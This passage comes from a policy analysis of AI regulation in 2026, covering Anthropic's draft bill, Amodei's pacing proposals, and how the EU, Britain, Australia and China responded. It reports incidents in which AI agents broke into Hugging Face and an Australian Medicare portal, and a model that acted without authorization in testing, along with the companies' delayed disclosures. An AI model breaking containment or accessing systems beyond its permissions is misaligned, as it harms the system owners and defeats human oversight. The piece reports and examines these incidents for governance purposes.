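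Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it required the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but did not mention the harm from leaving it running. He thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders directly.

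Cimino replied that halting a model is a substantial power and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wanted judges to act quickly in emergencies, as they can with urgent workplace dangers. He added that the draft did not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with the ban on other agencies suspending a model, and a final bill would need to specify which rule takes precedence. If Cimino is right, Commerce could repeat its June order against Fable 5 without going before a judge.

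Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, argued that the government should be able to take down a frontier model before debating the decision, since some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He also noted that workplace-safety officials can get a temporary order without notifying the employer.

Anthropic had good reason to fear giving an official broad discretion. The June order came without a detailed explanation, and Judge Lin had found that the government punished the company for its speech. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers for this reason. But the June framework already contained a good compromise, a temporary order that expires unless a court upholds it, whereas the draft made the government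 wait for a judge before acting.

Distrust of the White House also doesn't explain the rest of the draft. Stopping state courts from suspending a model would not protect Anthropic from a hostile president.

### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

The draft defined a catastrophe as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

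Cimino said that Anthropic had taken this threshold directly from California law. He was right about the figures, but California's SB 53 uses them mainly to define the risks that a company must assess and write about. A high threshold there spares companies from writing reports about minor faults. Anthropic's draft also used the figures to determine when the government could stop a model. By the time officials can prove that 50 deaths are imminent, they may have very little time to prevent them.

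The critics thought the summer's events suggested the threshold was too high. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted that none of the incidents developers had disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

### Reporting incidents

The June framework gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It defined four kinds of incident: theft or malicious modification of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. The draft kept a duty to report critical incidents to Commerce. According to Cimino, it also required a report "when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems".

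Evaluators, too, would have to tell Commerce about any imminent risk they found, within 72 hours of completing their assessment. But they could certify their own qualifications, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This was the evaluator shopping that Anthropic had warned about in June. The draft included no licensing and gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators later.

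Bores complained that the draft's reporting deadlines were weaker than those in some state laws. Cimino said that Anthropic was working on stricter reporting rules and was still considering how to prevent evaluator shopping.

The draft did improve on existing proposals. It let a court halt a model that a company was using only internally, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement. Bullock credited it with giving evaluators continuing work and better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would, and Hashim praised its security rules. It also protected whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act did not.

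### Testing the draft on the Hugging Face break-in

Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and no published account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion. Mowshowitz concluded that, under such thresholds, an incident like this "would not trigger anything".

That claim is too strong, because a court could block a model over an imminent risk of catastrophe. Commerce could have argued that hundreds of agents breaking into other companies' computers might soon cause far more damage, though it would probably have lost. OpenAI did not identify its models as the attackers until a week after the attack ended, so Commerce had nobody to take to court during the attack. By the time OpenAI identified them, it was containing the agents, and a judge who owed Commerce no deference might well have decided that the danger had passed.

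The containment clause is the other reason. By Cimino's description, it would have required OpenAI to report the break-in, because the agents had escaped OpenAI's restrictions and entered another company's systems. The June framework would probably not have covered it, because its loss-of-control category required a death or an injury.

When the duty to report began matters more than whether a report was due. If it began on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, a report would have added little, because the company told the public the next day. But in late May an OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet. If that counted as gaining access to outside systems, the government could have learned of the problem weeks before the attack.

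The clause might not have covered Anthropic's own incidents, because Claude had an open internet connection by mistake and did not have to break out of anything. Requiring a report whenever a model enters a system without the system owner's permission would cover the incidents at both companies.

### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published a much stronger set of proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five things that a federal law should contain:

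1. Developers assess a powerful model's risks before they train or deploy it.
2. Outside testers and auditors examine the model, and the government can block it if it is unsafe.
3. Each company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement.
5. Companies may train or deploy more capable models only once they meet matching safety standards.

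Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to, and that any company would be unwise to let it. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that METR had found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

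His proposed speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait. He compared the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control.

The wait would slow a fast process much more than a slow one. If a company took a year to train each model, a 60-day wait would disrupt its work fairly little, especially as its researchers could keep using the previous model. But if each model could build the next in a day, a 60-day wait would limit the company to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. People would have some time to study each generation before it influenced the next.

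Six generations a year could still mean very fast progress. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said nothing in the essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that a fixed wait limits how often models improve but not how much they improve each time. Amodei's fifth principle is meant to address this, but it depends on safety standards that nobody has written.

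The essay went far beyond the October draft:

| Subject | Framework, June | Draft bill, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law | Override only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Override disclosure, evaluation and reporting rules, and state suspensions of models | Federal law mainly a floor; states free to go further in most areas |
| Evaluators | Independent; licensing and random assignment suggested | Registered, but certify themselves | Embedded in the company |
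| Blocking a model | Several options, including for missing or poor evaluations | Court order, only for imminent catastrophe | Government may block models that fail safety tests |
| Wait before a model helps build the next | None | None | 60 to 90 days |
| Limits on overall pace | None | None | Safety standards to meet before each advance |

Amodei contradicted the draft on state law. thezvi quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Cimino had said in October that the pacing proposals were too new to turn into legal language. That explains why the draft omitted them, but not why its clause on state law was weaker than what Anthropic had published four months earlier.

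Cimino's other explanation was that the bill needed votes from members of Congress who would support it only if it restrained regulation somewhere. Trading concessions for votes is reasonable, but Anthropic made this one in its opening offer. Mowshowitz also objected to the timing, because the draft would have overridden state laws in the last months of a Republican Congress, just as support for stronger rules was growing. After Democrats won the House in the midterms, Anthropic had less reason to make that concession.

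### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic itself adopted a weaker version of the wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. By the same arithmetic, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, so it tests the procedure more than it limits speed. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait.

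A longer wait would hurt Anthropic more if its rivals did not wait, which is a fair reason to ask for a law. But Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, and the boundary can be hard to draw. For example, a tool that finds faults in a model's reasoning may also help make the next model smarter.

The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the training delay, and that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

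Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training start in January. Anthropic also kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. The delay therefore reduced its future revenue and possibly its lead, but had little effect on its current income. METR's evaluators, who now work inside the company, could confirm the dates if their agreement allows it.

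### The share offering

Another reason to believe in the delay is that Anthropic had disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its share offering, which warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. Unlike the many risks in a prospectus that never materialize, the disclosure was a specific claim about something the company had already done, and investors can sue if such a claim is false.

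Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* called the listing the largest initial public offering in history. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* cited a CNBC report that the shares had risen about 9%.

The rise in the share price is a poor measure of what the delay cost. Investors had been able to read about the delay for a month, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its indexes.

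Going public requires Anthropic to tell investors the truth about anything important to the business, which makes it riskier to hide a dangerous incident or invent a safety measure. But shareholders also expect profits, and the Business Times column suggested that Anthropic might have to soften its principled approach to Washington. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. They can defend a costly delay more easily than most boards could, though they don't have to choose one. Shareholders who dislike the decision can still sell, which would hurt employees paid in shares.

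### Conservatives, founders and the case for a ban

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) described Amodei as asking the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on every frontier company. The implied charge of self-dealing has some merit, because rules modeled on what Anthropic already does, such as using embedded evaluators, would burden it less than its rivals. The charge fits the proposed speed limit poorly, because the legal wait would be at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted and would most restrict the companies that improve their models fastest.

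In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, argues that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects companies with "armies of lawyers" to end up writing the rules aimed at them. The leaked draft supports his second point, because a leading company had written it. But the draft also restrained officials in the way he wanted, by involving a judge, setting a high standard of proof and making a single agency responsible, and safety advocates condemned it for those restraints. A law needs to let the government act quickly and let a company challenge the decision soon afterwards.

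Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders thought Amodei's proposals were far too weak. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote in response to the essay. In September, he and Sanders had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

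The pause would give the industry a strong reason to help Congress agree on rules, an advantage its sponsors could emphasize more. Developers that dislike regulation currently gain whenever Congress fails to act, but under a pause they would lose. The permanent ban is harder to apply, because someone would have to decide before training whether a model would surpass human abilities, and existing models already surpass people at some tasks and fail at others.

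Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The first reason is serious, since an American law would not bind China. But it applies only to the United States stopping alone, and leaves open whether he would support a pause that China joined. Casar and Sanders dispute his claim that companies can build AI safely, and he needed to offer more evidence for it after the summer's break-ins.

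Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubted that regulators could judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do. They feared that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a good objection to treating a passed test as proof of safety, but failing a test is still a good reason to stop a model.

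### Whether Anthropic will support its own proposals

Bullock called the essay very good but said he didn't expect Anthropic to act on it. He wrote that the company had supported "exactly one federal bill" and that this bill did none of the sensible things in the essay. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong state and federal laws.

His account of the past is too harsh, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when no other major developer would. But there is other evidence for his view of its federal lobbying. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had been working on a bipartisan AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic put the bill on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R),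 Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek orders against them. Both positions match the October draft. Punchbowl's report relies on unnamed sources, who may have wanted someone to blame for the delay.

Amodei promised that getting as much of his five principles as possible passed into law would be one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock proposed writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

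### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI had published a federal blueprint eight days before Anthropic's June framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's blueprint specified the preemption of state law far more fully than how to measure a model's danger, where to set the thresholds or who should assess it. Anthropic's October draft had the same imbalance, since it was precise about what states could not do but left evaluators to certify themselves.

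In June the two companies had differed most on state law, because only Anthropic insisted that the federal law replacing it would have to meet a minimum level of strength. The October draft removed much of that difference, but Amodei's essay restored it.

On the day the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a post calling for "common standards for superintelligence" and for safeguards to be in place before companies deploy more capable systems. This resembles Amodei's fifth principle, but Altman described it as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Amodei's proposals were more detailed and included a waiting period of a specified number of days.

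Bullock observed in October that Anthropic had done more than other frontier developers by writing a bill at all. Doing so also carried a risk that OpenAI had avoided with its more general proposals, because critics could examine the draft clause by clause and catch Anthropic contradicting itself.

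## Governments outside the United States, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI supported regulation in general while resisting particular rules, first in Europe and later in America. The European Union's draft AI Act placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as those in hiring and education. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents obtained from the European Commission, the EU's executive, to show what changes the company wanted. In a white paper of September 2022, OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself". It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have made a model high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exemptions for modest uses such as drafting job descriptions, and to be able to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a long official assessment.

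The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and gave developers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same outcome, so it isn't clear how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair. Eight months after the white paper, Altman asked the Senate to require licenses for future systems. A company can consistently believe that GPT-3 is fairly harmless and that a much stronger model would not be. But in the same month that he testified, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety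 measures but refused to let officials make them a legal minimum. His criticism fits the white paper, which described those measures at length as a reason to keep OpenAI's models out of the strict category.

### The code of practice

The AI Act, which the EU agreed on in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Anthropic later used in its framework. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

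Signing the code is weak evidence that a company is concerned about AI, because the Act binds the company either way and the code makes compliance easier to prove. Companies that had never asked for binding limits signed alongside Anthropic. The choice Musk's company made suggests that it found the safety chapter easier to accept than the chapters on transparency and copyright.

### What Brussels can do, and what it has done

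Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, while California's SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million. The Commission therefore already has much of the authority over dangerous models that Anthropic was asking Congress to create.

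The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, had found the regulator very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about ten companies received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety questions covered protection against theft, the access that developers give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then impose a fine.

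Virkkunen shares many of the developers' fears. She told TVN24 that future dangers might include biological weapons and terrorists with access to advanced models. At a conference in Dublin, she warned that companies were competing so hard that they might neglect safety, and that they were not spending enough time and money on testing, as Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* reported. She treats her distrust of the companies' conduct as a reason to enforce the law, whereas American critics such as Sacks used doubts about the companies' motives as a reason to reject regulation.

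### Do the rules cover a test that goes wrong?

The summer's break-ins were an early test of the Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay but leaves some doubt about how serious an incident has to be. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the July disclosures before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But OpenAI filed no formal report on the later "RubyGems" incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

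By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon. She said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This is a harder problem than concealment because a legal duty to report doesn't help a company report what it hasn't noticed.

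The companies may also have a legal defense. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, relaying a Euronews report, says that experts therefore doubted whether the Act covered the break-ins. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, warned that this exemption left Europeans unprotected. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, but that similar incidents in future might not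 have to be reported.

Regnier's reading fits the law's purpose, since an exemption for laboratory research shouldn't protect a company whose experiment has left the laboratory. But it would cover only incidents with effects in Europe. A model that broke into an American company with no European customers might show the same danger, and the Commission would have no clear right to be told about it.

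On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The powers had taken effect four months earlier, and Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI had told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

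The delay may be due to legal caution, a shortage of staff or fear of the US government. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had about 125 employees, which Benifei considered far too few. Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers the Commission might fine are American.

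### Waiting for Mythos

Regulators also need access to the models. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, but they had not yet discussed access (iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*). When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, Regnier avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic may therefore be only partly responsible for the delay.

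By late July Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency analyze Mythos, but the Commission was still negotiating the terms of its own tests. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that the Commission wanted to protect essential European infrastructure during the tests and keep Anthropic from learning sensitive information. The June export order had also caused delays. According to The New Indian Express, the EU took months to test Mythos after the order, and an EU official admitted that the same problem could arise again.

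The order gave America's allies a new reason to worry about warnings from American developers. If Washington believes that a model is dangerous, it may cut off everyone, including friendly governments, hospitals and banks, without giving them a say. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the most important task was to develop European models faster so that Europe would not depend on American or Chinese ones. That would protect Europe's access to models, but it would also add developers to the race that she thinks is crowding out safety tests. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has proposed talks with the leading developers on the pace of AI development.

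### Britain tests the models and courts their makers

Britain had the access to Mythos that the EU wanted, although no law guaranteed it. In May, according to The Decoder, UK AISI was the only government body in Europe that had tested the model directly.

The British government had spent more than a year building relationships with AI companies. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic about using AI in public services, and in July 2025 it signed one with OpenAI that also covered investment in data centers and closer work with UK AISI. Neither memorandum is legally binding. The government therefore examines the companies, may become their customer, and wants them to invest in Britain.

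The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to place binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by September 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. One defense of the delay is that Britain gets much of what a law would provide without the argument over powers and exemptions under way in Brussels. Developers have let British experts see models early, and those experts have published their results.

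A tester that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason not to offend them. UK AISI doesn't seem to have been lenient with Anthropic, since it reported in August that Mythos 5 had acted without authorization during a test. The greater worry is that it never sees some models and versions, because companies choose which ones to submit. A minister who hopes for a new data center may also hesitate to complain or propose a law.

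Personal ties add to the concern. Rishi Sunak, who set up UK AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. George Osborne, a former finance minister, runs OpenAI's program for working with governments and wrote to the Commission in May to explain the company's offer of access. Neither appointment is evidence that the companies have influenced a test. Such ties would matter less if a law let the institute demand access to any frontier model, because access would no longer depend on good relations.

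### Australia and the late email

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had given it a harmless task inside a training and evaluation environment: researching public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it broke into the portal, ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files there (Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen medical records or data about individual patients.

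This breach did much less damage than the one at Hugging Face, but it is more troubling in one way, because the Medicare model was only looking for statistics. The agents in July were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI could say that it had asked them to hack something.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing past training after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. That was 84 days after the breach and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public later that month and raised it at the United Nations.

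Jason Kwon, who had written OpenAI's letter against California's SB 1047 in 2024, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, and that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

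OpenAI quickly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but only after the victim had announced the break-in. It waited longer to disclose the Australian breach, which nobody in Australia had noticed. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it when it could have stayed silent. But Australia was relying entirely on OpenAI's honesty, so the delay damaged trust more than it would have if the government could have found the breach itself.

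Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately, even with incomplete information. The week before, the company had warned the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents and said it was spending over $500,000 a day on searching its records. Kwon also supported mandatory reporting, which the Australian government was considering. OpenAI would find such a rule hard to oppose after a scandal, but the rule would require the company to do what it had just failed to do voluntarily.

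Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. Australia couldn't check this claim, just as it couldn't have found the Medicare breach. Anthropic's first search for incidents in July had missed one.

### China accepts the danger and rejects the remedy

Chinese officials have also warned about AI. When the UN Security Council first discussed AI in 2023, China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China signed the Bletchley declaration later that year, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI.

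China's government opposes the American chip export controls that Anthropic supports and that Amodei wanted to keep even during a slowdown. The state-run Global Times called his plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. That is a fair description of part of the plan, because Amodei says openly that democracies should stay ahead, but it isn't evidence that he invented the danger.

The theory of cheap talk helps explain why China might listen to one part of his message and dismiss another. China and the United States both lose if an AI system escapes control or helps terrorists build a biological weapon, so each has some reason to believe the other about those dangers. Their interests are nearly opposed on chips, so Beijing sees a warning paired with a request for export controls as part of the request.

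Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. After the summit, the United States announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The agreement largely covered interests the two countries shared and didn't require China to accept the chip controls.

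A government can report only the incidents it knows about. If an American model had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Medicare in June, and OpenAI had reported it just as slowly, Washington might not have been able to tell Beijing until September. In the meantime, Chinese investigators could have mistaken the intrusion for American espionage. The channel therefore depends on companies reporting quickly to their own governments.

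### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September, the day before the summit, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. Amodei said that AI, "if managed poorly", could be a risk to humanity as a whole. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common standards for testing models. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that he wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments and a system for notifying countries of incidents.

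The ban would be easy to agree on because an international convention has prohibited biological weapons since the 1970s, whatever tools a country uses to make them. Verification would be the valuable part, and that convention has never had a system for it.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). This went further than Anthropic's written policy, since the company had removed its promise to pause from that policy seven months earlier. Altman told the Council that AI companies were not necessarily locked into a race and had slowed down alone before. Yoshua Bengio, who also spoke, said that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be "trapped in a race", because the race resulted from their own choices (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI,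 Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

Bengio is right that nobody forces a company to build the next model. But one company's restraint may not slow the others, which is why Amodei wanted common standards. Altman's remark makes it harder for OpenAI to blame competition if it releases a model too soon.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was the most skeptical speaker. He wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but criticized "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery. He thought the greatest danger was that a few companies and countries would control powerful AI, and he recommended open-source models as a remedy. His business depends on such models, so he had an interest in promoting them. But his company had also been the victim of OpenAI's agents, and said it had used AI to defend itself, so he had more direct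 experience of the danger than most skeptics.

The Security Council could do little with any of these proposals without the agreement of the United States, which can veto its resolutions. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

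## The warnings set against what happened, 2019 to 2026

By December 2026, many of the developers' warnings were old enough to check. A warning with a date fails if the event hasn't happened by then. A warning that something "could" happen at some point counts as right once it happens, but deserves less credit because nothing could have proved it wrong. A warning about what a model can do is right if tests show the ability, even if nobody has yet used it to cause harm.

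By these rules, ten of the warnings stood as follows in early December:

| Warning | Claim and conditions | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People might use GPT-2 for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing | OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse" by November 2019 | Not borne out |
| OpenAI, August 2019 | The problems of large models will "grow, rather than diminish, over time" | Criminals have used later models for theft and extortion | Borne out |
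| Altman, May 2023 | Models might copy themselves and escape onto the internet, so developers should test for this | OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in 2026, but there is no public report of a model copying itself | Borne out on escape only |
| Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others, May 2023 | AI poses a risk of extinction; no date or probability | Nothing yet could confirm or refute it | Too vague |
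| Amodei, July 2023 | "Substantial risk" that by mid-2025 to mid-2026 AI fills in all the missing knowledge for biological weapons, without appropriate guardrails | Mid-2025 models did not help novices complete the core task in a laboratory trial | Not borne out |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps "essentially all" within twelve | Just over a year later, the share at Anthropic was above 80% | Not borne out |
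| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years | Fewer young people work in exposed jobs, but there is no general collapse | Too early |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview will soon spread | GPT-5.5 performed about as well in British tests within weeks | Borne out |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Narrow jailbreaks of Fable 5 probably exist | Amazon found one within days | Borne out |
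| Amodei, September 2026 | Within 6 to 12 months, agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers | The period ends in September 2027 | Too early |

Most of the successes are modest. Anthropic's warning about jailbreaks, for example, concerned a product it was about to release and had just spent weeks testing. Two of the three failures are Amodei's dated forecasts, which were bolder and easier to check.

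### GPT-2 and its successors

OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2 but handled the mistake well. In August 2019, it wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's research or malicious use of the next smaller version changed its mind. This gave outsiders some idea of what evidence would affect the decision. OpenAI released the model in November and predicted that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as the output became more reliable and coherent.

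That prediction has proved more accurate. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarized cases that Anthropic published in August 2025. One criminal had used Claude to steal data and extort its owners, letting the model choose what to take and how much ransom to demand. North Korean workers had used Claude to fraudulently get remote jobs at American technology companies.

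### Biological weapons

The best public test of Amodei's 2023 forecast is a randomized trial published in 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modeled on the steps for producing a virus. About half could use the AI models of the time as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Of those with AI access, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

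These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling a novice's chances or reducing them. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though chance could explain that too. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

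The trial also took place at the start of the period Amodei had named, and no comparable trial of the much stronger models of mid-2026 appears to be public. Amodei was talking about missing knowledge, whereas novices in a laboratory may also fail because they lack manual skill. The score of "not borne out" is therefore provisional. But he told senators that the risk was substantial, and more than three years later nobody has publicly shown that AI fills in all the missing pieces.

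### Code and office jobs

Amodei made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, adding that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do and how to design it. In May 2026, two months after his later deadline for AI to write "essentially all" code, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of its new code. Anthropic builds coding models and uses them heavily, so the industry as a whole almost certainly fell short too. AI's share of new code grew, as he forecast, but more slowly than he expected.

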